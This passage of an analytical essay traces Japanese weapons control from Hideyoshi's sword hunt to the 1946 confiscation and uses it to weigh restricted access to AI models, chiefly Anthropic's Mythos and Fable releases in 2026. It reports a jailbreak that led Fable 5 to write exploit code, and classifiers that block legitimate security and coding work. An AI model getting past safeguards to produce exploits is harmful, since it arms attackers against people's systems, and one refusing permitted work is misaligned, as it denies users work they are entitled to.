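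Yabe also starts from the recipients. The 19 surviving originals and copies of the edict identify only seven with certainty, and he finds that most of these had missed the oath of obedience sworn during the emperor's visit in the spring of 1588. By Yabe's count, 28 lords swore the oath, and only Otomo Yoshimune also appears among the edict's recipients. The heads of the Kobayakawa, Shimazu and Tachibana houses were absent, as was Ryuzoji Masaie, to whom Hideyoshi wrote about peasants' swords that autumn. All four attended the celebrations for Mori Terumoto's visit to Kyoto in the summer.

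Yabe concludes that Hideyoshi used the edict to teach lords who had missed the oath that they now governed their provinces under his law, and that it had little to do with fear of peasants. This would also explain why the Mori copy survives among the papers of Terumoto's uncle, Kobayakawa Takakage, even though Terumoto received the letter on the road. Soon after they arrived, the court raised Terumoto to the highest rank of lords, who in Yabe's view made the law alongside Hideyoshi. Takakage was a rank lower, so the order went to him.

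The theory is ingenious, but it needs a separate explanation for four of the seven recipients. Otomo came to a later ceremony, Kato Kiyomasa was Hideyoshi's retainer with land in Kyushu, Kato Yoshiaki got the edict with the piracy order, and the temple got it because of the Buddha statue.

Yabe also counts about ten provinces under Hideyoshi's rule with a recorded sword hunt and more than forty without one, and infers that the policy was limited. But the provinces without one include Bungo, Higo and Awaji, whose lords received the edict. Either these lords ignored it or the records of their hunts have been lost, and if records were lost there, they could have been lost in many other provinces too. The provinces with a recorded hunt include Kaga, where Maeda Toshiie held land. Maeda carried out a hunt even though he had sworn the oath, and Yabe suggests that he may have been following the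 example of the lords who did receive the edict.

Yamamoto and Yabe are probably right that Hideyoshi did not send the same law to everyone on the same day. The copies differ too much in wording, and Yabe thinks Hideyoshi's clerks kept revising and issuing them for weeks. This does not show that the reasons in the text were a pretence, because Hideyoshi could have begun with the lords he had most recently brought under his rule and still have meant what he wrote about taxes and revolt.

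### From the Meiji rules to the Allied occupation

In 1872 the imperial government that had taken power in 1868 banned private possession of military firearms without a licence and required owners to register them and have them marked. Hunting guns were exempt. In 1876 it allowed only authorised people, such as soldiers and police, to wear swords, and only while on duty. Former samurai lost the privilege that had set them apart, but they could still keep their swords at home or carry them in a bag. The rules now separated the state's own officers from everybody else, which is closer to Weber's monopoly than anything Hideyoshi had attempted.

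Large-scale confiscation came only after Japan's defeat in the Second World War. In August and September 1945 the Allied command ordered the Japanese government to collect all weapons in civilian hands, partly because the Allies feared resistance from former soldiers. Japanese officials tried to exempt swords and argued that the police already had civilian guns registered and under control, but the Allies refused. In November the Ministry of the Interior told the police to inspect every household. Neighbourhood associations passed on the order, and police spread rumours that the occupying troops had special detectors and would court-martial anyone they caught. Some people buried their weapons.

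By the end of March 1946 the authorities had taken 897,786 Japanese swords, 144,407 spears and 384,212 hunting rifles. They had also taken 395,891 other rifles and nearly 23,000 machine guns, many of which had presumably belonged to the army. Owners could apply to keep swords of artistic value. Minamimoto Yuki (2025) describes papers from Takayama, a city in central Japan, for 22 such swords. The owners had to set out each sword's history.

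Fujiki used the postwar confiscation to argue that Hideyoshi had not disarmed the people. He estimated that before it Japan had at least one sword for every three households. With about 15.8 million households, that means more than five million swords, while the March 1946 count comes to only about one for every 18 households. The count leaves out swords that were collected later, hidden or kept with permission, but the gap is wide. Hatanaka objects that sword ownership in 1945 is weak evidence of what happened in 1588.

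Like Perrin, Fujiki had a modern cause in mind. He wrote that the Japanese had chosen to leave their weapons unused for four centuries, and connected this with Article 9 of the post-war constitution, in which Japan renounced war. Hatanaka replies that this account leaves out Japan's wars from the late nineteenth century onwards.

Enomoto argues that modern Japanese gun control began with the occupation. In June 1946 the Ministry of the Interior, after close consultation with the Allies, banned civilians from possessing guns and swords but allowed licences for hunting guns and artistic swords. A 1958 law keeps the general ban in force today. On this view the United States, whose constitution protects the right to bear arms, founded one of the world's strictest systems of gun control. Enomoto is right about the ban, but licensing is much older. The Meiji government had required licences for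 military guns since 1872, and villages had decided who could be trusted with a gun long before that. Enomoto also acknowledges that force alone cannot explain why the Japanese public kept supporting the ban after the occupation ended in 1952.

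## The case as a precedent for restricting access to AI

Most people who bring Japan into discussions of AI use Perrin's story about guns. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that people had delayed or abandoned, to judge whether they could do the same with advanced AI. He lists "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" as a delay caused by government policy. But the shogunate never outlawed guns, even in Perrin's account, and peasants held licensed ones for most of the period. Maas's argument doesn't depend on this example, because he has dozens of others, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He thinks restraint was easier when a single institution controlled a technology, when nobody could profit from it until it was finished, or when the public disliked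 it. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that people thinking about AI should not dismiss evidence just because it comes from premodern societies. That is reasonable, but the evidence still has to be accurate.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, wrote about Japan in his book on containment, *The Coming Wave* (2023). An extract, *From the Page* (2025), defines containment as the ability to control, limit or if necessary close down a technology at any stage. According to the paraphrase in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, Suleyman counts the Tokugawa shogunate's resistance to foreign technology among the attempts that failed in the long run. Maas and Suleyman therefore draw opposite lessons from the same government. A delay of two centuries would satisfy anyone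 who wants time to prepare for a dangerous technology, but not someone who wants to eliminate it permanently.

Suleyman comes closer to the idea behind the sword hunt when he discusses the state. akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quotes his view that a monopoly over violence is "the surest way to enable peace and prosperity". A reviewer in Raspberry Pi Official Magazine noticed that at the start of the book Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the complete removal of a technology, but by the end he means something closer to regulation. The reviewer points out that containment in the second sense has often worked, for example with guns.

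Two other collections of restrained technologies leave Japan out. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccine trials among the valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. The research group AI Impacts, which published her essay, covers similar ground in its catalogue *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. No serious author seems to have used the sword hunt as a precedent for AI, so the comparison that follows is this reference's own.

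### The argument from precedent

An argument from the sword hunt to AI could run as follows:

1. In sixteenth-century Japan, weapons that ordinary people could own endangered public order.
2. Hideyoshi collected those weapons and left arms only with an approved class.
3. A long peace followed because he had done so.
4. Some AI capabilities would endanger public order in a similar way if anyone could have them.
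5. Therefore a government that confines those capabilities to approved hands can expect a safer country.

The first premise is sound. The second is true of swords in some provinces and largely false of guns. The third is the weakest. Within twelve years of the edict, Hideyoshi had invaded Korea and the daimyo had fought another civil war, using armies that the edict did not disarm. The civil wars did not end until 1615. The peace that followed lasted more than two centuries, although villagers still had thousands of guns.

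A theory by the economists Samuel Lee, Ilari Passivirta and Alexander Zentefis may help to explain this. According to the summary in ovr.news' *Weapons' Impact Depends on Economic Conditions* (2026), weapons deter attacks but also raise the death rate, and which effect prevails depends on the returns to investment. High returns let deterrence prevail and strengthen peace, but when returns are low, the extra deaths discourage investment, which leads to more violence. The summary gives Tokugawa Japan as an example of peace under an order that contained firearms. If the theory is right, a village with secure fields and somewhere to take its disputes could keep its guns without much danger, and Hideyoshi's successors gained more from providing that security and a way to settle disputes than he did from collecting swords.

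The case still supports the more modest claim that a strong central authority kept order for a long time by deciding who could use weapons and for what, and by punishing violations harshly. Whether that is an argument for restricting AI depends on how similar the AI restrictions would be to those on weapons.

### Two restrictions in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

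Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would take less care. It chose restricted release, in which a developer offers a model only to approved users. It gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, by which time the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

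A week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that detected risky requests. Anthropic then passed those requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The second restriction came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, said it knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real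 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that these flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company argued that new releases would practically stop if the government treated every developer this way. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

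Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the episode ended. The company tested a range of less capable models, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and promised government testers earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to everyone again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

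Paying subscribers can now use Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, although those on cheaper plans pay by usage, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Access to Mythos has also widened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that a security product for business customers now scans their code with Mythos 5. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks. The Glasswing partners have moved into one of these tiers, Specialized Access.

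### What the rules restrict

Hideyoshi's edict restricted possession of weapons, whereas Anthropic restricts use of Mythos. Its partners never possess the model and instead send requests to a copy running on servers that belong to Anthropic or a cloud company. This resembles the Tokugawa arrangement in which a farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord. However, a lord could not monitor every shot, while Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Neither restriction stopped production, and Anthropic continued to develop new models.

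*The futility of trying to lock up software* (2026), published by the South African news site Daily Friend, argues for punishing criminals instead of restricting tools. Its author once objected to a bill against hacking tools by comparing them to crowbars and knives, which also have honest uses. The communications department then rewrote the bill to forbid possession only when the owner intended to commit a crime. The shogunate's 1610 order against armed village disputes likewise punished the use of weapons.

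The shogunate could deter villages by threatening punishment because it knew where every village was. The same threat deters much less when someone who attacks a hospital's computers may be anonymous and in another country. This is a good reason to control the most destructive capabilities before anyone misuses them, but a weaker reason to block routine work such as finding common bugs.

### Who keeps access

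Warriors gained from being exempt. Peter Josty writes in *Resistance is futile, or is it?* (2026) that the shogunate restricted guns to maintain the dominance of the samurai. Access to Mythos Preview was also valuable to Anthropic's partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it, and that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was also vetting who could use its cyber models.

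Anthropic justifies its choice by the number of people who depend on the partners. It estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison accepted the restriction because the software industry needed time to prepare. Hideyoshi had no comparable argument for exempting warriors. He could not have ruled without their lords.

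Others worry more about who decides on access. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued in its letter *Open platforms beat power plays* that both Anthropic and the government had shown they could cut off other people's access. The digital rights group EFF called the export controls a further step in the administration's retaliation against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official quoted in Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, welcomed the outcome but saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

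Retaliation is hard to prove because the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. That omission is also a strong objection to the procedure, since a government that can shut down a product in an evening without giving detailed reasons could do the same to any company it disliked. Anthropic's list had a similar weakness because the company chose the members itself. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such projects.

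Amazon's position shows why independence matters. It was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and its report led to the shutdown. One person told Axios that every sport separates the referee from the players, though nothing suggests that Amazon acted improperly.

### Copying

When a lord's officials confiscated a village's sword, someone had to find iron and pay a smith to replace it. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is much easier to take away, as Fable's users discovered. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run with the right hardware, is practically impossible to recall.

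*When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, an association of IT professionals, offers US controls on encryption as a different precedent. The United States once treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal investigations followed the release of the encryption program PGP in the early 1990s, and the government spent years trying to keep the technology inside the country, but "ultimately, it lost." Encryption is a closer match to AI than swords are because both are software. The match is still imperfect, since an ordinary home computer could run PGP, while the largest AI models need expensive hardware.

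Approved holders can also lose what they hold. Suleyman's example, in akos.ma's notes, is the WannaCry attack, which used software that a leading state's security services had created and then lost to a leak or theft. A short list of users reduces this risk without removing it. Each of the roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June added employees and accounts that an intruder could target. But stealing a partner's login would only let the thief use the model, and Anthropic could cut off that access.

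Defenders of restricted release mostly accept that the capabilities will spread. Anthropic wrote that cheap models with powerful cyber skills "are around the corner". It argues that partners can fix many flaws before then, and the 10,000 they found in about two months suggest that even a short head start is useful. The length of the lead depends on the task. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched everything Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so there was no lead for that kind of work. The report's tests did not include the harder exploits that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

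### Rivals abroad

Hideyoshi disarmed people within the country he ruled. The shogunate later kept most foreigners out, under a policy that *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* says lasted 214 years. A peasant who lost his gun could not order another from a foreign supplier, and Japan's rulers feared no invasion for most of that time. Neither condition holds for AI. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

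The June directive reversed Hideyoshi's approach by exempting a country's own citizens and excluding foreigners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the order allowed Americans to use the models in theory but amounted to a blanket ban in practice. Anthropic opposed the directive but not the aim of staying ahead, and wrote in its Glasswing announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

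Daily Friend argues that export controls undermine that lead, because a country that cannot buy American models has the strongest possible reason to build its own. Ng likewise saw businesses and governments hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. The argument is plausible, but China was already building capable models, and controls that lasted 18 days cannot show how much harder China would try if they were permanent. They do give foreign customers reason to doubt their supply. The daimyo of Sendai, who had a hidden gun works, had similarly concluded that he could not count on the shogunate.

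### Protection in return

Hideyoshi and the Tokugawa gave villagers courts and some protection from bandits, so villagers needed weapons less. People without access to Mythos also get something in return, because they use the operating systems and browsers that the partners repair. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and later created a $35 million fund of credits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the fund as support for people who patch widely used free software.

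Flaws must still be patched once they are found. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that concluded defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" for now, because attackers with AI could find and exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them. More encouragingly, the same article reports that customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker public model.

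Restrictions also weaken some defenders. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged to Axios that Fable 5 might block legitimate security work. The classifier Anthropic added after the June episode flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A small company that cannot join a trusted programme must wait for others to find flaws in its software, while an attacker may already have a comparable tool.

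Japanese lords faced the same problem with farmers' guns, and mostly responded by licensing them. A model that finds software flaws is similar, because defenders and attackers both need it to find them. The case for wider access is therefore strongest for people who maintain software that others rely on, and Anthropic has moved towards giving them that access since August. But its help remains voluntary, and nobody outside its programmes has a right to have their software repaired, whereas the shogunate's courts were part of government.

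### Licences instead of disarmament

In Perrin's account, Japan gave up a technology, whereas the companies and officials in these episodes want to keep AI and decide who uses it. His account is relevant to Maas's question of whether societies can refuse to develop a technology, but the village gun registers are a better guide to tiered access. Like the registers, Anthropic's programme ties access to a user's work and allows that access to be withdrawn. Both also rely on people close to the user, in the village or the approved organisation.

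Anthropic's system compares well with Hideyoshi's in one respect. Peasants inherited their status, but a security team can apply for a higher tier, and capabilities that only partners had in April reached many more defenders within six months. Leaks are more worrying with AI, however. The shogunate could survive the guns that villagers hid from its inspectors, partly because each one could arm only one person at a time. If someone stole a model's weights and published them, any number of people could use the model without a licence.
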